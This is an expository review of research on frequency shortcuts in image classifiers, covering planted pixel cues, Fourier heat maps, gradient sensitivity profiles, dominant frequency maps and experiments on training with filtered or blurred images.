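The paper's theory explains why flat amplitudes make learning so much harder. It considers a single artificial neuron trained to separate two kinds of signal that have the same average and the same correlations between pairs of pixels, but different phases in one grating. If N is the number of pixels and the amplitudes are flat, the neuron fails with far fewer than N³ training examples and succeeds with somewhat more than N³ log² N. Going from 16-by-16 to 32-by-32 patches multiplies N by 4 and N³ by 64. Amplitude information lies in the pairwise correlations, and when these do carry the signal, learning takes roughly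 N examples, up to logarithmic factors, according to the earlier theory that Ricci and colleagues build on.

The neuron starts with random weights, so its overlap with the useful direction is only about 1/√N. With flat amplitudes, the useful part of the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, or about 1/N². For a 16-by-16 patch, N is 256 and the useful part is about 1/65,536, which provides almost no training signal. If the relevant grating is one of the strong ones in the images, its extra variance raises the useful part to about 1/N, or 1/256. The neuron can then quickly learn the group of strong gratings and afterwards narrow down to the relevant one.

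Ricci and colleagues prove the N³ result but only conjecture the speed-up, which they support with partial calculations and simulations. The argument also holds only if the informative grating is strong. In photographs the strong gratings are mostly coarse, so networks may learn the positions of large structures before those of fine contours. Ricci and colleagues did not test this, since they compared amplitude with phase regardless of frequency.

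### Why strong frequencies have an advantage

An older line of theory deals with frequency more directly. Implicit bias is the preference that a training method has among solutions that all fit the data. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, build on a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear convolutional networks, which have no steps such as the ReLU between their layers. Convolution in the image is multiplication in the spectrum, so a network with L layers multiplies each frequency by L weights in a row. Their product v is the network's overall weight on that frequency. In the simplest case, with one channel, Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent heads towards solutions that classify the training examples correctly while keeping this sum small:

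$$\sum_k |v_k|^{2/L}$$

Suppose two frequencies are equally useful and equally strong, so the network can put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each. With one layer, the sum is 1 for the concentrated solution and 0.5 for the spread one, so the network favours spreading the weight. With two layers, the sum is 1 for both. With four layers, it is still 1 for the concentrated solution but about 1.41 for the spread one. Deeper linear networks therefore favour solutions that rely on few frequencies, which is close to the definition of a frequency shortcut.

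Godfrey and colleagues add the statistics of natural images to explain which frequencies win. They study weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, in place of the implicit preference. For one layer, the penalty multiplies the weight that a frequency would otherwise have by

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+\lambda}$$

where τ is the variance of that frequency across the training images and λ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 8 at 4 cycles per image and 1/8 at 32, in line with the 1/f rule, and λ is 1, the network keeps 89% of the first weight and only 11% of the second.

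Variance also affects the order of learning. In a simple linear regression, each weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the variance in its direction, so the weight at 4 cycles would converge 64 times faster than the weight at 32. But if the low frequency does not help predict the label, its final weight is near zero and there is almost nothing to learn. A frequency has an advantage when it is both strong in the images and informative about the class, so a high frequency can still be learned first if it separates the classes much better.

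Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary nonlinear networks trained on either normal or high-pass-filtered photographs. They measured how much the output changed when the input was altered slightly at each frequency. Networks trained on normal photographs were most sensitive to low frequencies, while filtering the training set shifted sensitivity towards the frequencies that remained. In one family of networks close to the idealised design, more layers and stronger weight decay made sensitivity match the frequency content of the training images more closely, as the theory predicts.

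The theory fits some other cases less well. Some of its predictions failed in networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers and are a defining feature of ResNets. Results were also very different with a training objective that compares images with one another and doesn't use category scores. And the networks trained on high-pass images kept some sensitivity to the lowest frequencies, even though these never varied in the training images. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the random starting weights explained this sensitivity and concluded that they probably did not. They suspect it comes from the nonlinear steps, small filters and pooling that the theory omits.

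### Learning from noise or a single pixel

If networks learn whatever predicts the label most easily, a cue with no connection to the object should be able to displace its shape. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added such cues to CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. They used three kinds:

- Black and white specks covered between 3% and 6% of the pixels, with a different density for each category.
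- Faint noise came with a shift in overall brightness of up to 50 grey levels, again set by the category. Most of this cue is therefore at zero frequency, the lowest possible.
- One pixel out of 50,176 had a position and colour that depended on the category, with some random variation.

Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet. When test images contained the specks or single pixel that matched their category, accuracy was almost perfect. When the images contained another category's cue, accuracy fell to chance or below because the networks classified them by the cue. Without a cue, accuracy was near chance for most combinations of network and cue type, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better in the single-pixel test.

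The single pixel is a less extreme case than it sounds. A photograph 32 pixels wide has at most 16 cycles across it, and enlarging it adds hardly any finer detail, so the inserted pixel supplies almost all the content in most of the range up to 112 cycles. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the results were very similar on photographs left at their original size. A pixel in roughly the same place also changes the average image of its category, so the network can detect it without the demanding phase learning that Ricci and colleagues describe.

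The network came to depend on the pixel even when it had already learned to recognise the objects. One VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs before Malhotra and colleagues trained it further on images with the pixel. It then scored close to chance on photographs without the pixel and 0% on photographs with another category's pixel. In another test, where only three of the ten categories had the pixel during training, the network recognised the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy but still depended on the pixel for those three.

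An imperfect cue also reduced accuracy. When 90% of the training images contained the pixel, accuracy on images without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on unaltered photographs. Accuracy improved as the pixel became rarer, but it had not fully recovered even when only 70% of the training images contained the pixel. Weight decay, which is meant to encourage more general solutions, made the problem worse.

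Replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed Gabor filters made the network less reliant on the planted cues. These filters respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, much like cells in early visual cortex. When the filters were tuned to periods of at least 4 or 5 pixels, the specks and the single pixel made little difference, though the brightness-shifted noise still had some effect. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 fell from around 95% to around 70%, partly because the modified network did not use colour and used only one stripe width at a time. Malhotra and colleagues point out that the filters would not block a misleading cue at a frequency they let through. The researchers also knew exactly what to remove at test time because they had planted the cues themselves, whereas a cue in ordinary photographs first has to be found.

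## Finding the frequencies a trained classifier relies on

To find a cue that nobody planted, researchers change the spectrum of test images and record how a trained network's predictions change. Adding energy at one frequency measures how easily that frequency disrupts the predictions. Deleting a frequency tests whether the network can still classify images correctly without it, and deleting all but a chosen few tests whether those few are enough. The same frequency can score high on one of these tests and low on another.

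### Adding one wave at a time

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured disturbance with a Fourier heat map, which they computed from a trained network and a set of labelled test images.

1. Pick a frequency (i,j) and make a grating U at that frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.
2. Add the grating to each test image X with strength v and a random sign r, which is either +1 or −1: $\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
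3. Record the share of images that the network now gets wrong.
4. Do the same for the other frequencies, and colour each point of the spectrum by its error rate.

For CIFAR-10, v was 4. This changes a typical pixel in a 32 by 32 image by 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the stripes are easy to see but the object usually remains recognisable. For ImageNet, v was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by about 0.07 in an image 224 pixels wide.

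On both collections, a normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with random pixel noise, and networks trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to fool them. Both kinds of training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

The method is slow because every point on the map requires a pass through the whole test set. The ImageNet maps cover only the central 63 by 63 points of the spectrum, or up to 31 cycles per image along each axis. Since each grating accounts for two points, each map requires about 2,000 gratings. With 50,000 test images, one map takes about 100 million classifications.

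A heat map also tests every frequency with a grating of the same strength. Under the 1/f rule, a grating that matches a photograph's own content at 4 cycles per image is 8 times as strong as the photograph's content at 32 cycles. A network may therefore fail on fine stripes because it has never seen such strong ones, even if it makes little use of fine detail.

A better heat map does not guarantee better performance on real disturbances. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average frequency content as simulated fog and added it to CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency gratings, and fog has most of its energy at low frequencies. But its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the normally trained network. The noise matched the strength of fog at each frequency but not its spatial structure.

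### Reading sensitivity from the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues needed only one calculation per image, the input gradient. For every pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Standard software computes it in a single backward pass through the network.

An image x is the inverse Fourier transform of its spectrum, so the chain rule converts a gradient over pixels into a gradient over gratings. With suitable scaling the Fourier transform is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, and the conversion is then just another Fourier transform:

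$$\nabla_{\hat x}L=\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here L is the loss and x̂ is the spectrum of the image. Squaring the magnitude of the result at each point gives a power P(u,v). Krishnamachari and colleagues then calculated the share of this power in each ring of the spectrum, leaving out the zero frequency:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}P(u,v)}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}P(u,v)}$$

The distance r(u,v) from the centre is rounded to a whole number. Averaging the shares over 1,000 images gives the network's sensitivity profile.

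The profiles depended strongly on the training images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive over a wide range, with a peak in the middle. The profiles also depended on the network's design. InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a ViT was more sensitive to middle and high ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Krishnamachari and colleagues also added single gratings to the test images, and the most harmful gratings had frequencies roughly where the gradient profile was highest.

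These profiles are easy to misread because P_k adds up all the points in a ring, and larger rings contain more points. The ring at 56 cycles per image has about seven times as many as the ring at 8. A network equally sensitive to every grating would therefore have a profile that rises steadily up to 112 cycles per image. A peak in the middle does not mean any one middle-frequency grating has an unusually large effect. This may partly explain why Godfrey and colleagues instead found the greatest sensitivity at low frequencies.

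A network can be sensitive to a frequency that contributes little to its decisions. For example, a classifier's score might be the strength of a coarse grating plus four times the strength of a fine one. The gradient is then four times larger for the fine grating, so the gradient's power is 16 times larger at that frequency. But if a typical image has a coarse grating of strength 8 and a fine one of strength 1, the coarse grating contributes 8 to the score and the fine one only 4, so deleting the coarse grating lowers the score more.

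Real networks may well behave like this. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* argues that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. This is compatible with the heat maps, because fine stripes can easily disrupt a network's predictions even if it makes little use of fine detail.

### Deleting frequencies

Deletion measures the effect of content that the images already contain. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the importance of a frequency as the drop in accuracy when a mask removes it from the test images. They remove whole bands because removing a single frequency may have almost no effect, and testing every frequency separately may be impractical for large images.

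Abello and colleagues chose frequency bands with equal shares of what they call energy. They used five bands for the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for faces and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. The most damaging bands were the third and fourth on CIFAR-10, and the second and third on SVHN. On the animals and faces, the lower bands tended to matter most. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three families of convolutional networks, lost different amounts of accuracy but showed a similar pattern across bands. Abello and colleagues concluded that frequency bias may be more a property of the data than of the network.

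They also found that deleting higher bands reduced accuracy more for each unit of change in the pixels. This may be partly because they defined energy as the magnitude of each coefficient rather than its square, so their bands have equal total amplitude but unequal power. Under the 1/f rule, a high band with the same total amplitude as a low one has less power, so deleting it changes the pixels less.

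A drop in accuracy can also have more than one cause. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed frequencies above 5 cycles per image from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet50 fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. Another ResNet50, which they had trained to respond mainly to low frequencies, still scored 78.3% on the same blurred images, so the images contained enough information to identify most of the objects. The first network may have relied on the missing detail, or it may have misclassified the images because they looked unfamiliar.

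### Dominant frequency maps

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used deletion to find the frequencies that matter for one category at a time. Their method takes a trained network, a category and its images.

1. Delete one frequency from every image of c, in all colour channels, and record how much the loss rises.
2. Restore it and test the next frequency, until all of them have a score.
3. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss.
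4. Keep the top 5%. A mask that lets through only these frequencies is the dominant frequency map, or DFM, of category c.
5. Apply this mask to the test images of all categories, and count how many the network labels as c.

Measuring the change in loss instead of accuracy makes small effects easier to detect. Deleting one grating rarely changes the predicted label, but it can slightly lower the probability the network assigns to the correct class, which raises the loss.

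The last step gives two rates. The true positive rate is the share of images of c that the network still labels as c. The false positive rate is the share of images from other categories that it labels as c. For example, suppose a test set has ten categories with 50 images each, and a mask keeps only the dominant frequencies for "lighthouse". If the network labels 40 of the 50 filtered lighthouses correctly, the true positive rate is 40/50 = 0.8. If it also labels 90 of the other 450 images as lighthouses, the false positive rate is 90/450 = 0.2.

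Wang and colleagues set no fixed cutoff for how high both rates must be to indicate a shortcut. The table shows their results for two ImageNet-10 categories. SIN is a form of training that replaces objects' textures to emphasise shape.

| Network | Container ship, true positives | Container ship, false positives | Siamese cat, true positives | Siamese cat, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
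| ResNet18 with SIN | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| VGG16 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

On whole images, ResNet18 had true positive rates of 0.94 for container ships and 0.98 for Siamese cats, with false positive rates of about 0.01 for both. After filtering, it recognised 27 of the 50 container ships and mislabelled 85 of the other 450 images as container ships, so about three quarters of its "container ship" answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues count this as a shortcut, along with the Siamese cat result for the network trained with SIN.

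The false positive rate is hard to interpret, however. A network that labelled every degraded-looking image "container ship" would have true and false positive rates of 1 without using any evidence about ships. The gap between the two rates is therefore informative. It is only 0.28 for container ships in VGG16, but 0.76 for Siamese cats in the ordinary ResNet18. With 5% of the spectrum, that ResNet18 can recognise most Siamese cats and distinguish them from nearly everything else. This result fits the idea of a sufficient set of frequencies better than the container ship result does, but its false positive rate is too low for it to count as a shortcut under the 2023 rule.

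### Searching for combinations

Deleting one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that matter jointly. If two frequencies carry the same information, the network can use either one, so deleting just one barely changes the loss. Both then rank low, even if deleting them together would greatly increase the loss.

For this reason Wang and colleagues developed hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS) in 2025, which tests whole sets of frequencies. It takes a trained network and a sample of training images as large as the test set. For ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 categories, it works as follows:

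1. Divide the spectrum into patches of 56 by 56 points. The search also uses shifted, overlapping patches to avoid problems at the borders.
2. Draw 500 random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
3. Filter the images with each set, run the network, and compute the loss separately for every category.
4. For each category, keep the sets with the lowest loss.
5. Draw new random sets of smaller patches from inside the surviving sets, and again keep 60% of the patches. Continue through patches 28, 14, 8, 4 and 2 points wide.
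6. After the sixth stage, take the set with the lowest loss for each category as its DFM.

Keeping 60% of the remaining spectrum at each of the six stages leaves about 5% of the original (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The search tries 5,500 sets in all: 500 at each of the first three stages, 1,000 at each of the next two, and 2,000 at the last.

HFSS took 220 hours on one graphics processor for a ResNet18 on ImageNet-1k. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2023 method would have needed 8,500 hours, extrapolating from its running time on ten categories. HFSS is faster because it narrows the search in stages and computes the losses for all categories in parallel.

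HFSS also found sets of frequencies that were closer to sufficient for classification. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-10, the true positive rate for airliners was 0.88 with the HFSS mask and 0.08 with the 2023 mask. For oxen the rates were 0.90 and 0.02, and for container ships 0.76 and 0.54. For zebras, however, the rate was lower with the HFSS mask (0.70) than with the 2023 mask (0.80), so the random search does not always find the best set.

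Some of the improvement comes from how HFSS selects frequencies. It tries thousands of filters and keeps whichever one makes the network most confident in the right label, whereas the 2023 method looks for frequencies whose removal hurts the network's performance. A network could do well on the frequencies HFSS selects even if it uses quite different ones when given the whole image.

### How many categories have shortcuts

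For ImageNet-1k, Wang and colleagues used only the true positive rate. They counted a category as a shortcut category if this rate exceeded a threshold t on images filtered by the category's own DFM. The table gives the number of such categories, out of 1,000, after the sixth stage.

| Network | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
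| ResNet50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-b | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

The number of categories with a shortcut depends almost entirely on the threshold, which is the share of a category's images that the network must still recognise. In ResNet50, 5% of the spectrum is enough to recognise more than a tenth of the images in each of 421 categories, but more than half of the images in only 33. Shortcuts that pass a threshold of 0.9 are very rare in all four networks.

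The number also depends on how much of the spectrum the mask keeps. After the third stage, when about 22% remains, 642 categories pass the 0.5 threshold in ResNet18 and 890 in CCT. Wang and colleagues found little visible difference between the images at that stage and the originals, apart from some filtering artefacts, so recognising them is little evidence of a shortcut.

The two convolutional networks have fewer shortcut categories than the two transformers at most thresholds, but these results don't establish a general difference between the designs. At t = 0.5, ViT-b's count is much closer to ResNet50's than to CCT's, and CCT's weights came from a different source than those of the other three networks. All four designs are also fairly old, dating from 2021 or earlier.

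CCT's high count could reflect a strength in handling degraded images. It also beat ResNet50 by 57.7% to 48.9% on ImageNet-C, a collection of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. A network that handles degraded images well will recognise more categories from 5% of the spectrum, and the threshold rule counts each of them as a shortcut. The rule would also assign 400 shortcuts to a person who could name half of the filtered images in each of 400 categories.

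### Sufficient sets and necessary ones

A high true positive rate shows that a set of frequencies is enough for the network, but the network may not need that set. To test whether it does, researchers have to delete those frequencies and keep all the others. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, ran both tests on a VGG11 network trained on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet categories.

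They froze the network and put an adjustable mask in front of it, with one weight for each frequency. An algorithm then tuned the mask to keep the loss close to its value on the whole image while making the weights as small as possible:

$$\min_M\;\sum_x e^{\left[L(\Phi(\bar x),y)-L(\Phi(x),y)\right]^2}+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1$$

Here Φ is the network, x̄ is the image after the mask M has filtered it, y is the correct label, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The sum normally runs over the whole validation set, but Karantzas and colleagues also tuned a separate mask for each image.

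These single-image masks kept very few frequencies. The network performed as well as before on the filtered images, although they looked like meaningless texture to Karantzas and colleagues. When the researchers instead deleted the chosen frequencies and kept the rest, they could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance dropped by about 45%. This second test is better evidence that the network relies on the chosen frequencies, because the first showed only that they were sufficient.

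A weakness of the single-image masks is that the algorithm tuned each one using the image's correct label, so the mask itself may steer the network towards that label. When Karantzas and colleagues applied the masks to adversarially altered versions of the same images, the network's original performance returned. The masks may have removed the harmful changes, or they may have steered the network towards the correct label. Applying a mask tuned on one category to images from another would help to separate the two explanations. The false positive rate for a DFM comes from this kind of test.

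Repeated searches also cast doubt on whether any one set is necessary. Wang and colleagues ran HFSS five times on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, trying 15,000 sets each time. The lowest losses were mostly similar across runs, but the selected frequencies sometimes differed. For airplanes, for example, the filtered images had stripes at different orientations. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut corresponds to a kind of visual pattern, which different sets of frequencies can produce. If several sets are each sufficient, the network may not need any particular one. Training a network to ignore the frequencies in one DFM could therefore leave the shortcut in place.

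The frequencies in a DFM may also belong to the object itself, as with a zebra's stripes. Images of container ships have more energy than those of the other ImageNet-10 categories at frequencies that correspond to horizontal and vertical lines, which could come from the stacked containers. Images of Siamese cats have more energy at low frequencies, and Wang and colleagues describe the shortcut in the network trained with SIN as shape-based.

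### Filtered images are unfamiliar

A network trained on ordinary photographs has had no training on images with 95% of their spectrum missing, so its prediction for such an image may depend on what the filtered image happens to resemble. Some of the published figures suggest that this happens.

For VGG16, the 2023 method produced masks for "ox" that kept the top 1%, 5% and 10% of frequencies. All three come from the same ranking, so each contains the smaller ones. The true positive rate was 0.76 with the 1% mask, 0.22 with the 5% mask and 0.10 with the 10% mask. If the top 1% held real evidence of an ox, adding the next most relevant frequencies should have helped, or at least done little harm. With the 10% mask, the network classified 10% of ox images and 11% of all other images as "ox". The high rate at 1% probably had more to do with how heavily filtered images look than with oxen.

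The evidence that shortcuts carry over between networks has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT with the masks they had computed for the ResNet18 trained with SIN. The ViT recognised 92% of the filtered container ships, with a false positive rate of 0.25, which they took as a sign that it could exploit the ResNet's shortcut. But the ResNet itself recognised only 6% of container ships through that mask, so although the ViT could use the frequencies the mask let through, they can't have been a shortcut for the ResNet.

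A network trained on filtered images would be familiar with them, but it would be a different network from the one under study. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when the images looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% when only nearly invisible fine detail remained. These results show how much information each part of the spectrum contains, but a network trained on unfiltered photographs may not use it.

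Unfamiliar images are a particular problem for the 2025 rule because it ignores false positives. Only one category, "window screen", passed the 0.9 threshold in ResNet18. The network recognised 66% of window screens in unfiltered images and 94% after filtering. Wang and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that the network relies mainly on the dominant frequencies and has failed to learn other features of the category. But keeping a few scattered frequencies tends to leave repeating patterns like that of a window screen. The filter may make many kinds of image look like window screens, which would also raise the true positive rate.

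Measuring the false positive rate would help to decide between these explanations, and it would add less than a fifth to the computation. Applying all 1,000 final masks to 50,000 test images takes 50 million classifications, while the search itself takes about 275 million (5,500 sets with 50,000 images each). Even a few thousand images from other categories would reveal a mask that makes the classifier label almost any image a window screen.

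## Frequency filters that leave the category recognisable

A network that misclassifies an image after a mask has removed 95% of its spectrum may have had too little information left to identify the category. A milder filter that leaves the object recognisable to people is a better test, because the evidence for the category is still there and a network that has learned the category should be able to use it. Jo and Bengio (2017) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) this way in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*.

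They wanted to explain why networks do so well on new photographs yet fail on adversarial images, which are altered in ways people barely notice. They suggested that networks rely on superficial statistics, including typical spectra, that training and test photographs share.

### Two masks and three versions of each dataset

Jo and Bengio set three conditions for a suitable filter:

- People recognise the objects almost as well after filtering as before.
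- The filtered images have clearly different statistics from the originals.
- Networks trained on one version lose a noticeable amount of accuracy on the other.

The third condition is the result the experiment is meant to find. Requiring it makes sense if the aim is to find at least one harmless-looking filter that exposes a weakness, but it also means the published gaps may be larger than a typical filter of this kind would produce.

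They used two filters. The radial mask is a low-pass filter with a sharp cutoff at r cycles per image:

$$M_r(u,v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For CIFAR-10 they set r to 11, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 points in the spectrum of a 32 by 32 image. Under an exact 1/f rule, the remaining points hold roughly 85% of the contrast energy, which helps to explain why the objects stay recognisable. For the house numbers of SVHN they set r to 4.25, which keeps only 61 points, but the digits stay recognisable because they are large, simple shapes.

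The random mask sets each point of the spectrum to zero with probability 0.1. Jo and Bengio drew the mask once and applied it to every image, with a different pattern for each colour channel, so some draws visibly distort the colours. The filter is gentler than "10% of frequencies removed" suggests. Each grating occupies two points, and the mask as defined zeroes each point independently, so a grating loses both points only 1% of the time and one point 18% of the time. Losing one point halves the grating's strength, assuming the program keeps only the real part of the filtered image.

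The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Filter all the training and test images with each mask, which gives three versions of the dataset: unfiltered, radial and random.
2. Train a separate network on each version.
3. Test every network on all three test sets.
4. For each network, subtract its lowest accuracy from its highest. The difference is its generalisation gap.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracies calculated from the error rates that Jo and Bengio report. The network is a 200-layer ResNet. The last row is for a network trained on all three versions together.

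| Trained on | Unfiltered test | Radial test | Random test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94.78% | 76.63% | 88.74% | 18.15 |
| Radial | 93.65% | 92.93% | 82.91% | 10.74 |
| Random | 93.53% | 65.81% | 94.10% | 28.29 |
| All three | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% | 1.88 |

The network trained on unfiltered photographs has a gap of 94.78 − 76.63 = 18.15 points. The network trained on randomly filtered images has the largest gap, 94.10 − 65.81 = 28.29 points. Jo and Bengio's headline figure of 28% therefore compares two kinds of filtered image, and the 18-point gap is the relevant one for a network trained in the usual way.

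Very little of that 18-point drop comes from lost information. The network trained on radially filtered images classified 92.93% of them correctly, so the images still contain enough information to identify nearly every object. The ordinary network scored 16.3 points lower on the same images because it did not use information that a network of the same design could use after different training.

Transfer in the other direction was much better. After training only on radially filtered images, the network scored 93.65% on unfiltered photographs, slightly more than on radially filtered ones, so the unfamiliar fine detail did not hurt its performance. This may hold only for mild filters, since transfer in this direction was also poor in a later experiment with much stronger blur on larger images.

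On SVHN, the ordinary network's gap was only 6.43 points, even though the radial mask removed far more of the spectrum. This agrees with Krishnamachari and colleagues' gradient profiles, in which networks trained on house numbers were most sensitive to low frequencies. The gap depends on the dataset as well as the filter.

### More layers and combined training

More than doubling a network's depth clearly did not close the gap, although a deeper network might learn more abstract features and so transfer better. Jo and Bengio compared 92 layers with 200 on CIFAR-10. The gap fell from 20.21 to 18.15 points after training on unfiltered images and from 11.54 to 10.74 after training on radially filtered ones, and stayed at about 28.3 after training on randomly filtered ones. They conclude that depth makes almost no difference. Each figure comes from one network with one random seed, so a change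 of a point or two could be chance.

Training on all three versions closed the gap to 1.88 points. The combined network came within half a point of the best specialist on every test set. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small loss of information in the radial images, which even the radial specialist could not recover.

Jo and Bengio nevertheless doubt that combined training teaches a network the category. They compare it to adversarial training, which protects a network against the kind of attack it trained on but not against attacks in general. They think the network has more likely learned superficial robustness to these particular filters, and that some other filter would produce a new gap.

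Experiments with other distortions support the second part of this. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) trained one network from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. On the others, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a network trained on ordinary colour images. One kind of random noise scatters black and white pixels, and another changes the brightness of every pixel a little. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other. Adding more distortions to the training set didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on everything except one kind of noise still did far worse on that kind than a network trained only on it, which scored above 70%.

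Poor transfer to a new distortion does not prove that the network hasn't learned the category, though, because it may just be unable to handle that distortion.

### Classifying from the high-frequency remainder

The converse test keeps the frequencies that the radial mask removes. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each CIFAR-10 image in two at a radius of 12 cycles per image. (This is a different group from the one that developed dominant frequency maps.) The low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part looks nearly empty. They show eight test images for which a ResNet18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly.

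A network that uses information people can't see could pass Jo and Bengio's first condition in the wrong direction, because its answer would follow the part of the image that is meaningless to a person. But Wang, Wu and colleagues selected these eight images to illustrate the point, so the images don't show how often this happens. Jo and Bengio's table gives a rough upper limit. With a cutoff of 11, their ordinary network misclassified 23.4% of the low-pass images and 5.2% of the originals, so between 18% and 23% of the images must have changed from right to wrong. The network might classify only some of these correctly from the high frequencies alone.

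Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on whole images. The table shows these networks' accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10% and their ordinary network scored about 86%.

| Radius of the split | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
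| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

They conclude that the link between low frequencies and the label generalises much better, which would explain why networks tend to learn it first. But these scores may understate how much usable information the remainder contains. A network trained only on faint detail had never been trained on the strong coarse structure of a whole photograph, which could easily mask the features it had learned. The ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues both trained and tested on high-pass images did far better.

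The claim that people see almost nothing in the remainder also needs care. Wang, Wu and colleagues assumed it without testing anyone. High-pass images are faint, and a network can use differences in brightness that are too small for a person to see. Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values of such images to make them visible at all. People may therefore miss the object because the contrast is too low, which is why studies of people control the contrast of filtered images. Krishnamachari and colleagues say that medium-pass and high-pass photographs remain hard to recognise even after their contrast is raised, but they did not measure this either.

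Wang, Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from larger pictures. They tested a network that finds and labels objects in everyday scenes, splitting the images at 128 cycles. Its score (mean average precision, out of 100) was 35.6 on whole images, 27.5 on the low-frequency part and 10.7 on the high-frequency part, so it could use the high frequencies to some extent. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it detected some objects better without the fine detail.

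### Recognisable to whom?

Jo and Bengio chose their cutoffs by looking at the filtered images. They print samples as evidence that the objects remain recognisable, and readers can make out most of them. But Jo and Bengio did not measure how many of the objects people could name correctly. People tend to find a filtered image easy to recognise when they see it beside the original or already know its label. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, so some objects are hard to identify even without a filter.

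Jo and Bengio also note that networks trained on either filtered set came within 1 or 2 points of the best accuracy on unfiltered images. They take this as a sign that the filtered images are perceptually close to the originals. The result shows that the filters preserved most of the information about the category, but it doesn't show how well a person could use that information.

The solution is to have people classify the same filtered images without seeing the originals, and to subtract their drop in accuracy from the network's. If filtering lowered people's accuracy by 5 points and the network's by 18, only 13 points would need a special explanation. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, collected the necessary data for a different set of filters. They asked 170 people online to sort original,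 blurred and band-pass photographs into 16 categories, and received 6,817 answers.

### Unfamiliar images or a shortcut

A network may fail on these images because it relied on the missing frequencies or, as with the heavier filters described earlier, because the images are unfamiliar. For example, the ripples left by the radial mask's sharp edge might disrupt a network even if it made no use of the missing frequencies. Studies of people often use filters with soft edges to avoid such ripples. Jo and Bengio say it would be unfair to compare a network's generalisation with a person's, because people have experienced an enormous range of lighting, viewpoints and partly hidden objects.

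Lack of exposure can also cause a shortcut. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, hypothesise that networks rely too much on high frequencies because their training sets contain no blurry images. People constantly see blur, at the edges of the visual field and in objects that are out of focus. On this view, a network trained on sharp photographs does not need to learn a rule that works without fine detail.

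It is easy to make a network familiar with blurred images. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) took a network trained on sharp photographs and trained it further on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. After a few passes through the images, the network had good accuracy on both. Training on blur from camera shake also helped with blur from defocus and moving objects, so the network had learned something more general than one particular filter.

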